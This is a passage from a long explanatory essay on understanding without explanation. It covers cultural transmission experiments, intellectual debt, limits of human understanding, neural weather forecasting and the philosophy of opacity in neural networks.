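People also prepare food using procedures they can't explain. Bitter cassava, a starchy root, produces cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the juice from the fibre and starch. They boil the juice to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. A cook who only boiled the roots would remove the bitter taste, and her family would probably feel fine at first. The remaining cyanide might take years to harm them, so she would be unlikely to connect their illness with her shortcut. Henrich argues that a cook is safer copying the whole procedure than trying to work out which steps she needs.

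Chemists can explain why the procedure works. Grating breaks open the root's cells, which lets an enzyme release the cyanide, and most of it then evaporates or washes away. So whether understanding is missing depends on which people one counts. The cooks of a village where nobody knows any chemistry may not understand the procedure, even though chemists elsewhere do.

### The wheel experiment

Nobody recorded how cassava processing developed, so it is hard to know how much the people who improved it understood. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which they could measure this kind of understanding. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements.

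The fastest arrangement of weights on the wheel is a compromise between two effects. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to set spinning, while weights further out on the top and front spokes can give it a better start because they pull it round as they fall.

The participants, who were students in Lille, worked in 14 chains of five:

1. The first student in a chain tried five arrangements, one after another, and saw the wheel's speed each time.
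2. The student then answered ten questions, each of which showed two wheels and asked which would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.
3. The next student received the last two arrangements with their speeds, made five more attempts, and took the same test.

By their last attempt, the first students in the chains had wheels that took about 29 seconds to cover the metre. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, and the best possible time was about 23. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, while random guessing would have scored about 3.3. The test is a fair measure of understanding in the sense used here, because students had to predict what would happen if the weights were in different places. So the wheels got much better, but the students' understanding stayed poor, though not zero.

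In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the hub, 17 received one about the wheel's balance, and six received one that covered both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. Students who inherited half of the correct theory did better on questions about that half and worse on the rest, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel and so had less chance to notice the other effect.

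A group in Lyon suspected that the test had hidden an improvement in understanding. "No difference" was always the wrong answer, but students might have expected it to be right about a third of the time, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains. The group built its own wheel, removed that answer, and wrote two longer tests of 24 questions. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with these changes, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

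A third version, in Gothenburg, complicates this explanation. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, also dropped the "no difference" answer, but their 90 participants' test scores rose only slightly and weren't related to the speed of their wheels. The quality of the written theories did improve, at least until the fourth generation, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues call the original test flawed because participants practise building wheels but are then asked to compare them. This is a reasonable complaint, but someone who understood the wheel should be able to do both. Some of the improvement in the theories may also have come from copying, since each participant after the first had read a predecessor's theory.

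The Lyon result shows that understanding can grow as a device improves, but not that the improvement depended on that understanding. In Lille, the wheels got about 70 percent of the way to the maximum speed without any measurable gain in understanding. Derex and Boyd wrote *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* in reply to an earlier article by two members of the Lyon group. In it, they accepted that people reason about technology in complex ways, but argued that individuals would need too much time and energy to acquire skills without learning from one another.

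Students who roll a wheel for twenty minutes differ greatly from people whose food depends on their tools. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris with Brian Wood and Robert Boyd, who had also helped to design the wheel experiment. The researchers interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who hunt with bows, and compared the bow-makers' beliefs with engineering research. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. These findings count against both the idea that traditional craftsmen merely copy and the idea that they had to understand the bow fully to develop such a good one.

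The Hadza bow-makers could still have understood the bow as a group if a few experts had known what the rest did not. The researchers looked for such experts because earlier reports suggested that the Hadza recognised some people as especially knowledgeable. They found no evidence that some bow-makers knew significantly more than others, or that older bow-makers knew more than younger ones. So the understanding that most bow-makers lacked was probably missing from the whole community, although engineers elsewhere had it.

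### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) says that people take on such a debt when they use an answer before anyone can explain it. People used aspirin for 72 years before anyone could explain how it worked. He also gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, though according to its leaflet nobody knows how. Zittrain thinks these debts are often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its workings were unknown. But he worries about how they accumulate, especially now that machine learning can produce unexplained answers in almost any field.

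He expects three kinds of trouble. The first is that people who have no theory of why something works can't easily tell when it will stop working. His example is a usually accurate Google image-recognition program that classified a photo of a cat as guacamole after students had altered the photo in ways no human viewer would notice.

A theory doesn't always prevent such surprises. Chemists used the discoveries of Vane and others to design rofecoxib, a painkiller meant to spare the stomach. It turned out to increase the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. Still, researchers who knew about prostaglandins had some idea where to look for the cause. They could also suspect similar drugs, which would have been harder if rofecoxib had been found by chance.

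Unexplained answers can also interact. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers who in 2011 each followed a simple rule to price the same used book about flies. One always charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, and the other always charged 127.059 percent of the first one's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. The cheaper copy cost roughly $1.7 million when a biologist noticed it, a price that would take 44 rounds to pass starting from $50. Both rules were easy to understand, and the biologist soon worked out what had happened. That would have been much harder if neither seller had been able to say how their prices were set.

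Zittrain writes that as the number of unexplained drugs grows, the number of tests for harmful interactions must grow exponentially. The growth is exponential only if testers have to try every combination of two or more drugs, which would take 1,013 tests for ten drugs and more than a million for twenty. Testing only pairs would take 45 tests for ten drugs and 190 for twenty. If testers knew how the drugs worked, they could skip most of these tests and concentrate on drugs that affect the same enzyme or organ.

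The third problem is who would find the missing explanations. Companies with the data to make useful predictions may be satisfied with answers that lack a theory, and may keep them secret, so academics who would like to explain them might not know they exist. If public funding also favours answers over explanations, fewer people will look for explanations.

Zittrain recommends keeping a kind of balance sheet that records where society relies on answers it can't explain, so that researchers can start with the most dangerous. He also suggests that companies deposit widely used algorithms and data where academics could study them. This would be useful, though the comparison with financial debt is only partly apt, because a borrower normally knows how much she owes, but nobody in 1950 could have said how much work it would take to explain how aspirin works or whether the explanation would matter.

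A debt is also something people can in principle repay. Zittrain himself wonders whether AI will produce phenomena that no human could ever understand, and "debt" would be the wrong word for those.

### Questions closed to the human mind

In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed a distinction between *problems*, which people have some idea how to approach, and *mysteries*, which remain as obscure as when somebody first asked about them. He suspected that some mysteries would stay that way because of how the human mind works. A rat can learn to take every second turning in a maze, but no amount of training will teach it to turn right only at the prime-numbered ones. Rats can't form the concept they would need, though the maze isn't mysterious in itself.

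Chomsky argued that human understanding must have limits because people are biological organisms. The genes that let an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, he thought that children learn a language quickly from little evidence because their minds are prepared for languages of a certain kind, and that they would struggle with other kinds. If scientists also depend on an inborn capacity for thinking of good theories, it will presumably suit some subjects better than others. This is a good reason to expect limits, but it does not show where they are. Chomsky suggested that free choice might be beyond human understanding, mainly because so little progress had been made on it, but that is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

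The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify one such limit in 1989. He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to some property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thought that human beings are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. His argument goes roughly like this:

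1. The brain has some natural property, P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could come to grasp P only by looking inward at their own experience, by observing brains, or by inferring it from what they find in these ways.
3. Looking inward acquaints them with their experiences, but not with how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. Observing brains shows them only things in space, such as cells and electric currents, and nothing of that kind makes it clear why there should be any experience.
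5. Inference doesn't help, because explaining physical observations never requires anything beyond more physical properties, and explaining experiences leads only to more facts about the mind.
6. So people can't grasp P.

McGinn could agree with everything Yudkowsky says about mystery. He thought that there was nothing miraculous about consciousness and that a different sort of mind might find P quite ordinary, but he denied that human minds ever would.

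The fifth step is the weakest. Physicists came up with electromagnetic fields to explain what they observed in magnets and wires, although fields are nothing like either. It is hard to rule out in advance that a future concept of this sort could help to explain consciousness. Researchers also don't have to study experiences and brains separately. Anaesthesia researchers can change the dose, record brain activity, and ask patients afterwards what they were aware of. They haven't found P, but any concept they introduced to explain all of these results together would not have to be purely physical or purely mental.

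Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys. Monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't understand the question. People understand questions about consciousness, at least well enough to argue about them, and Dennett took this as a sign that they could understand an answer. His objection makes McGinn's position less natural than it first appears, but doesn't refute it, because people may be able to ask a question they can't answer.

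### Thinking with instruments and colleagues

In 2017, the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied that McGinn had confused being unable to find a correct theory with being unable to make intuitive sense of one. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, but mathematicians can calculate distances in one. Physicists often say that quantum mechanics makes no intuitive sense to them, yet they can work out what would happen to a beam of electrons if they closed one of two slits. By the standard used here, they understand quite a lot about the beam. Vlerick and Boudry argued that McGinn had at most shown that an explanation of consciousness would always seem strange.

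They developed the point in a 2020 paper with the physicist Taner Edis. A person working alone with no equipment can't see ultraviolet light, keep a long calculation in their head, or live long enough to collect all the evidence for a theory of climate. But cameras can detect ultraviolet light, paper and computers can be used for the calculation, and colleagues can each collect some of the evidence. People can also combine these aids and keep inventing new ones. The paper concludes that anyone who says a question is permanently beyond human beings should show that no possible combination of such aids would help to answer it.

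That demand is probably too strict, since nobody could review every instrument that people might one day invent. Someone could establish a limit without doing so, for example by proving that the necessary evidence no longer exists. But it is roughly right to put the burden of proof on whoever claims a limit. McGinn made a claim about what people can never do, and an argument about one person reflecting on experience and looking at brains doesn't support that claim if people have other ways of finding things out.

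Help from colleagues also has limits, which depend on the obstacle. Mathematicians could divide up the classification of finite simple groups because each part of the proof was short enough for somebody to understand. If no single person can form a certain concept, sharing the work helps only if people can build the concept from simpler ones that someone can grasp. A thousand rats, for example, are no better than one at recognising prime numbers. People have sometimes found simpler concepts where none seemed available, as when mathematicians learned to reason about infinite collections by pairing off their members, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

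Vlerick and Boudry give a good reason to think that a group may understand what an individual can't, though they have not shown that human beings can understand everything. This is enough to distinguish divided understanding from the kind of mystery that interested Chomsky. If understanding of a telephone network is divided, people already understand all of it between them, so nothing about it is beyond human understanding, and it can't be a mystery to a community that includes those people. It may still be a mystery to a customer who can't reach them or whom they refuse to tell.

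Aspirin was a mystery to the whole medical profession in 1950, and the greenhouse was a mystery to its three installers on the night the heater kept coming on. Nobody in either group could explain what puzzled them. To show that something is a mystery to the human species, one would also have to identify an obstacle that better instruments, new concepts and more colleagues could not overcome. One engineer's failure to understand a whole telephone network, or a neural network, which people more often call a mystery, does not show that it is a mystery to a community or to the species.

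## Explanation and prediction in weather forecasting

Being able to explain the weather is different from being able to predict it. Meteorologists can explain in detail how a storm forms, but they can't say whether there will be one over Lisbon six weeks from today. They have also begun to use neural networks that often forecast the weather better than older methods, although nobody can fully explain how these networks do it.

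### Forecasting from the equations

Physicists worked out the main equations governing the atmosphere in the nineteenth century. These describe how air speeds up when the pressure differs from place to place, how the Earth's rotation deflects it, and how it gains and loses heat and moisture. Nobody can solve the equations exactly for the whole planet, so forecasters use an approximate method called *numerical weather prediction*:

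1. They combine measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere.
2. They divide the atmosphere into cells, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind.
3. A computer uses the equations to work out how every cell changes over the next few minutes, then repeats this until it reaches the day they want.

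Suppose a cell is 9 kilometres wide and its air is at 15 degrees. The cell to its west is at 12 degrees, and the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second. In one minute the air moves 600 metres, a fifteenth of the cell's width. A fifteenth of the cell now holds air that is three degrees colder, so the cell's average temperature falls by 0.2 degrees, to 14.8. A real model also has to include sunlight, rain, mountains and much else.

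The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best such models. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of monsoon forecasts, ECMWF's main forecast in 2022 had a 9-kilometre grid and went ten days ahead. ECMWF also ran an *ensemble* of 50 slightly different forecasts, which used a coarser grid and went 15 days ahead. If it rains in 30 of the 50, the chance of rain is about 60 percent. Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect, which is one way the explanation of the weather is incomplete.

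Having the right equations doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In 1922, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a six-hour forecast he had calculated by hand. It predicted a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals, more than the difference between a severe hurricane and a fine day, when the pressure had barely changed. His equations were sound, but small inconsistencies in his starting measurements had ruined the result.

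### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in a number from an earlier printout, which had rounded the stored value of 0.506127 to 0.506. He later recalled that the difference between the two runs doubled about every four days, and that they stopped resembling each other in the second month. This timing fits the size of the rounding error, which was about one part in 4,000. Twelve doublings, which take 48 days at that rate, multiply an error by 4,096.

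Real forecasts start with much larger errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate that forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, which found that errors doubled in five days. At that rate, a forecast that starts one degree out is off by 2^(t/5) degrees after t days, or about seven degrees after two weeks.

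With a fixed doubling time, however, two weeks is not an absolute limit. Halving the starting error always gains another five days, so better instruments could in principle extend forecasts indefinitely. In 1969, Lorenz gave a reason to doubt this. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system, and then spread to them. Suppose measuring the largest features gains seven days, including features half as big gains another 3.5, the next size down gains 1.75, and so on. The total approaches 14 days but never passes it. These figures are invented, but they show how a limit could remain however small the starting error. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

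Vonich and Hakim also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Meteorologists can still explain weather they failed to forecast. After a storm, for example, they can rerun their model with a colder sea to see how the storm would have differed.

### Forecasting without the equations

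Most neural weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere since the mid-twentieth century, usually using about 40 years of it. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and training adjusts its weights until its output is close to the state 6 or 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, forecasters feed the output back in as the next input.

No programmer gives such a network the equations of motion. Physics still comes in indirectly, because ECMWF made ERA5 by combining old measurements with a physics-based model. Most neural forecasts also start from an estimate of the atmosphere's state made in the same way. ECMWF is developing a model that forecasts directly from measurements, which Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-DOP*.

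ECMWF put its first neural system, AIFS, into regular operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version that summer. It runs both alongside its physics-based model and upgraded all three on 12 May 2026, according to its *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that, in tests on the weather of 2023, AIFS forecasts of surface sunlight and of wind at 100 metres were about as good as physics-based forecasts made a day later. A version that includes the sea had errors in wave height about 10 percent smaller, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).

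*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes that the neural system, the AIFS ensemble, has forecast wind near the ground better than the physics-based ensemble in the tropics and the north but worse in the south. ECMWF accepted some loss of accuracy in the latest version, and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* defends the upgrade partly on the grounds that it makes the forecasts more physically consistent.

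Google DeepMind's GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, also produce ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested both on land temperatures from 2022. On a standard measure of error for probabilistic forecasts, WeatherNext 2 did 25 percent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and GenCast did 17 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

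Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that physics-based models were better at forecasting records. Wessel and colleagues reply that most of the neural models in such comparisons give a single forecast and are trained in a way that favors cautious ones. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 is always wrong by 5, for an average squared error of 25. A forecast of 40 is right half the time and wrong by 10 otherwise, for an average of 50. A network trained to reduce squared error will therefore forecast 35 and miss a record of 40, even if its weights encode the correct odds. This is a good explanation of the disagreement, although the new results cover only heat in a single year.

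Results for tropical storms are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the storms' strongest winds. A related system, WeatherNext Cyclones, also trained on a database of storms. Its developers report that it predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models do, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* suggests that the fairly coarse data the system starts from contain more information about a storm's strength than experts had recognised. The accurate forecasts are evidence for this, but they don't show what the information is.

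### Storms stronger than any in training

Someone who understood how wind, heat and pressure interact in a weak hurricane might be able to work out how a stronger one would behave. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could do something similar in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, five times on each of five versions of the historical record. Then they tested it on 20 storms in Category 5, the strongest class.

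| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the record, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms everywhere in the tropics | Much too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Better than with none, but usually not as good as with all |

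In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The networks trained without strong storms forecast that the hurricane would weaken at first and then recover slowly. A forecaster could not have foreseen this failure from their ordinary scores, because they were as accurate on everyday weather around the world as the networks trained with strong storms.

The last row of the table is more encouraging because it suggests that a network can apply what it has learned from storms in one ocean to storms in another. But even the networks trained on every storm got a basic physical relationship wrong. Above the lowest layer of air in a hurricane, the inward push of pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the circling wind. In FourCastNet's forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A network can therefore predict how strong a storm will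 become while getting its structure wrong.

Newer models may do better on physics. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 reproduce how wind and pressure vary together in a storm, after allowing for the models' winds being too weak. However, both models were trained on a record that included strong storms, so this result doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question.

### The missing butterfly effect

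Another test measures how errors grow. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a neural model called Pangu-Weather from starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect, whereas in a physics-based model they grow explosively at first. Selz and Craig tested several more models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026). Some showed fast early growth, but only because of numerical noise in the computer's calculations.

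The problem remains in GenCast and other models that produce ensembles. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them over five days in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller features to larger ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. Three of them also had realistic amounts of energy in features of each size but lacked the expected flow of energy from small features to large ones.

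Vonich and Hakim suspect this may not be a fault. They calculated how each number in the starting state of GraphCast, another neural model, affected the later error, then repeatedly adjusted that state until the forecast was as close as possible to the actual weather. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. A set of 61 forecasts tuned to 32 days of weather kept some skill for 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, so the atmosphere could be predictable for longer than two weeks.

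Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Some of the tuning also compensated for GraphCast's faults. At four days, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent. And if a tiny disturbance had changed the weather in the third week, the same procedure might have found a slightly different starting state that matched the changed weather. Forecasts tuned to the first 14 days lost their advantage at around day 30, roughly two weeks after the tuning period ended. So the experiment shows, surprisingly, that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month if someone chooses its starting state with hindsight, but it doesn't show that the two-week limit is wrong.

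### Explaining the forecasts

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the sources of the neural models' accuracy "remain unclear", and propose one possible source. The training data leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. A network can learn the average effect of these features on large weather patterns without simulating them, which avoids the fast-growing errors they cause. If this is right, the models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect.

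They tested the idea on a simple set of equations that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow quantities and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow quantities, at long intervals, made good forecasts and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the quantities at every step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their errors in forecasting the slow quantities were about seven times as large.

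Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The one-hour version's were useful for only two, but it had much faster error growth. This comparison is weaker evidence because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

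The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one could work out past weather with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for future weather. Doing this with the full equations should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing them makes every small error grow rapidly. The proposed explanation covers this result too, since most of these errors would come from the small features that the data leave out.

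This is progress in understanding neural weather models, and researchers made it partly by changing what a network learns from and training it again, which they can't do with the atmosphere. But it explains why a network trained on coarse data might forecast well in general. It doesn't identify which weights in AIFS make it forecast rain for Lisbon on Thursday, or what would have to change inside the network for it to forecast sunshine. That understanding is still missing, though a forecaster may have good reason to rely on the forecast given its record.

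## Opacity in neural networks

An engineer who has the weights of a neural network that forecasts weather can repeat every multiplication behind its forecast of rain for Lisbon and still not know why it forecast rain. Philosophers call such a process *opaque* to that engineer. They first used the term for computer simulations, and they disagree about what the person must be ignorant of and whether that ignorance must be permanent.

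### Opaque to whom, and when

The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, a review of his 2004 book of that name, he was thinking of calculations that run too fast for people to follow in detail, or that have no explicit algorithm leading from input to output. Five years later, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions:

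- A process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter to its result.
- A process is *essentially opaque* to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Both definitions depend on who X is. The greenhouse was opaque to its three installers on the night the heater kept coming on, but stopped being opaque to whoever worked out the loop. Only the first definition includes a time, because the second is about what X could ever know. But people's limits can change too. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif considers opacity essential only to the extent that people have no realistic way around their limits, and a new instrument might give them one.

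Which elements matter also depends on who is trying to understand the process. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a computer did its sums correctly by checking the sums, but a meteorologist who wants to know why the network predicts rain needs other information. The two could agree on the facts about the network and still disagree about whether it is opaque.

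Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because they involve so many fast calculations that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. But he also wrote that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a way to solve a simulation's equations exactly. That would remove the opacity without any change in people's nature, so "essentially" seems too strong for such cases.

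Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, added a further level, *fundamental opacity*. A process is fundamentally opaque if no one can know all the elements that matter. Such a process is impossible to understand only if "no one" covers groups as well as individuals. For example, a telephone network will probably always be opaque to every individual, because nobody lives long enough to learn everything about it, even if its engineers understand all of it between them.

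People who have to act on a result also can't wait for a lifetime of study. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) focuses on whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps behind it in time. One reader asked whether cars, fridges and MRI scanners are opaque as well, since he didn't know how any of them worked. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances. Another reader answered more helpfully that experts can usually trace a broken bicycle or a batch of spoiled milk back to what went wrong, so a customer's ignorance is irrelevant to whether such things are opaque.

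Schliesser's test suits hospitals and courts, where a late explanation may be useless. But a process can fail the test even when experts understand how it works. For example, a pilot can't survey the workings of an engine during an emergency, but investigators with a hangar and several months often can.

### What developers know about a network

Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, a blog post, separates what people know about neural networks from what they don't. The developers of a large language model know:

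- its architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how they connect, and what each does to the numbers it receives
- the training rule and its objective, which is mostly to predict text
- every weight in the finished network.

For most of what the network does, they don't know:

- which internal processes produce the behaviour, such as mentioning clover in a poem about bees
- why training arrived at those processes rather than others that would have worked as well.

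A large neural network would remain opaque even if people read all its weights. One person reading a weight a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years to get through a billion of them, but a thousand people could do it in five weeks. They could also divide up the multiplications. Schliesser's post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised human computers in revolutionary France to produce huge mathematical tables. Each of them could do a step without understanding the whole, because a leading mathematician understood it and could in principle check every step. A thousand clerks who recalculated a language model's answer might be just as accurate, but nobody would understand the whole calculation as the mathematician did.

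Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that if a computer recorded the movement of every molecule in a glass of water, it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature in the resulting mountain of tape. Researchers who study language models face a similar difficulty, and they often also have to find out which larger patterns are worth looking for, while physicists already know to look for turbulence and temperature.

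The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, denies that speed is what makes computation opaque, since people can examine a calculation after it has finished. She distinguishes three things that someone might know about a program, and argues that knowing one does not guarantee knowing another:

| | What someone knows | How they might fail to know it |
|---|---|---|
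| Functional transparency | Which algorithm the program carries out | Programmers have added many local fixes to a climate model just to make it work |
| Structural transparency | How the code carries out the algorithm | Two cosmology programs contain errors that researchers notice only when they compare the results |
| Run transparency | What happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data | A cosmic ray flips a bit in a telescope carried by a balloon |

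A neural network involves two algorithms, the one that trains it and the one it learns. Engineers know the first because they wrote it. They can also follow an image through the layers of a small network and see how the network classifies it. But Creel points out that they still wouldn't know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each unit contributes. They lack functional transparency for the learned algorithm.

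Opacity can matter a great deal when a neural network decides which data to keep. One group of physicists at CERN was considering neural networks for selecting which particle collisions to save. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the system saves about 100. If the network had a systematic blind spot, the evidence would be among the discarded collisions.

Schliesser worries that language models have nothing like an aircraft's flight recorder, so investigators may be unable to trace a disaster to its cause. But a company that saved the input, the weights and any random choices could repeat the model's calculation almost exactly, and in that respect its record would be better than any aircraft's. Barr's team couldn't do this for the crashed Camry, because the car's memory was lost when it restarted. However, the team could read the Camry's code, while investigators of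 a language model would have a complete recording that they mostly couldn't interpret.

### A network with nine numbers

The problem of interpreting weights arises even in a tiny network. *Exclusive-or* is a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Boge and Grünke use it to explain how neural networks work. A single weighted sum can't compute it, because if either input alone adds 1 to the total, both together add 2. A network can do it with two *hidden units*, which are steps between the input and the output:

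- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, y is the output, and "max(0, …)" replaces anything below zero with zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A file containing this network would hold nine numbers: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2 and 0. Few people could tell from the list what the network does, but the explanation is simple. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, in which case the output subtracts 2 from the count.

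Someone might reach a slightly different explanation by recording only whether each unit is on or off. The first unit is on when at least one input is 1, so it seems to compute "or". The second is on when both are 1, so it seems to compute "and". The network would then be computing "or, but not and", which is a valid definition of exclusive-or and agrees with every row of the table.

The two explanations imply different results if an engineer changed the −2 to −1. If the first unit only signalled "or", subtracting 1 would be enough to cancel it, and the network would still compute exclusive-or. But the first unit outputs 2 when both inputs are 1, so the changed network would output 1 and compute ordinary "or". Someone who accepted the "or, but not and" explanation could predict all four of the original network's outputs correctly without quite understanding it.

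A different network gives the same four answers by another method:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Each hidden unit in the second network detects one input without the other, rather than counting inputs. Both networks give the same answers for the four original pairs of inputs, but other tests distinguish them. When both inputs are 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the second network gives 0. Switching off the second hidden unit makes the counting network wrong only when both inputs are 1, and the second network wrong only when the second input alone is 1.

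Both networks have zero error on the four cases, so the training objective does not favor either. A network that learned exclusive-or from examples might end up with either method, depending on its random starting weights. The same question of why training produced one process rather than another arises for large models. Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of a large model's possible inputs and alterations, so several incompatible explanations may fit all their results.

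### Which property causes the opacity

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge thinks that complexity is only part of the reason networks are opaque. Even in a small network that people could inspect, he writes, it isn't clear at first what the individual units are doing. The nine numbers support his claim, but the qualification "at first" is important, because anyone with a pencil can work out what those units do in a few minutes.

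*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives size a much larger role. Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights resulted from the training data. He then tests five properties that people have blamed for opacity. For each one, he imagines adding it to a simple model that everybody finds easy to understand and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

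| Property | What it means | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a huge number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values can fall anywhere on a scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its outputs don't simply rise or fall in proportion to its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal values need not stand for anything a designer had in mind | No | No |
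| Incrementality | It learns from small batches, and their order affects the result | No | Yes |

Nonlinearity and hidden units can both be easy to understand. A tax that starts above a certain income is nonlinear, and most people can follow it. Someone who uses "mass" as shorthand for volume times density has combined two measurements into a third, much as a hidden unit does. However, no one could understand a list of a million nested "if" statements, even though each one is easy to read.

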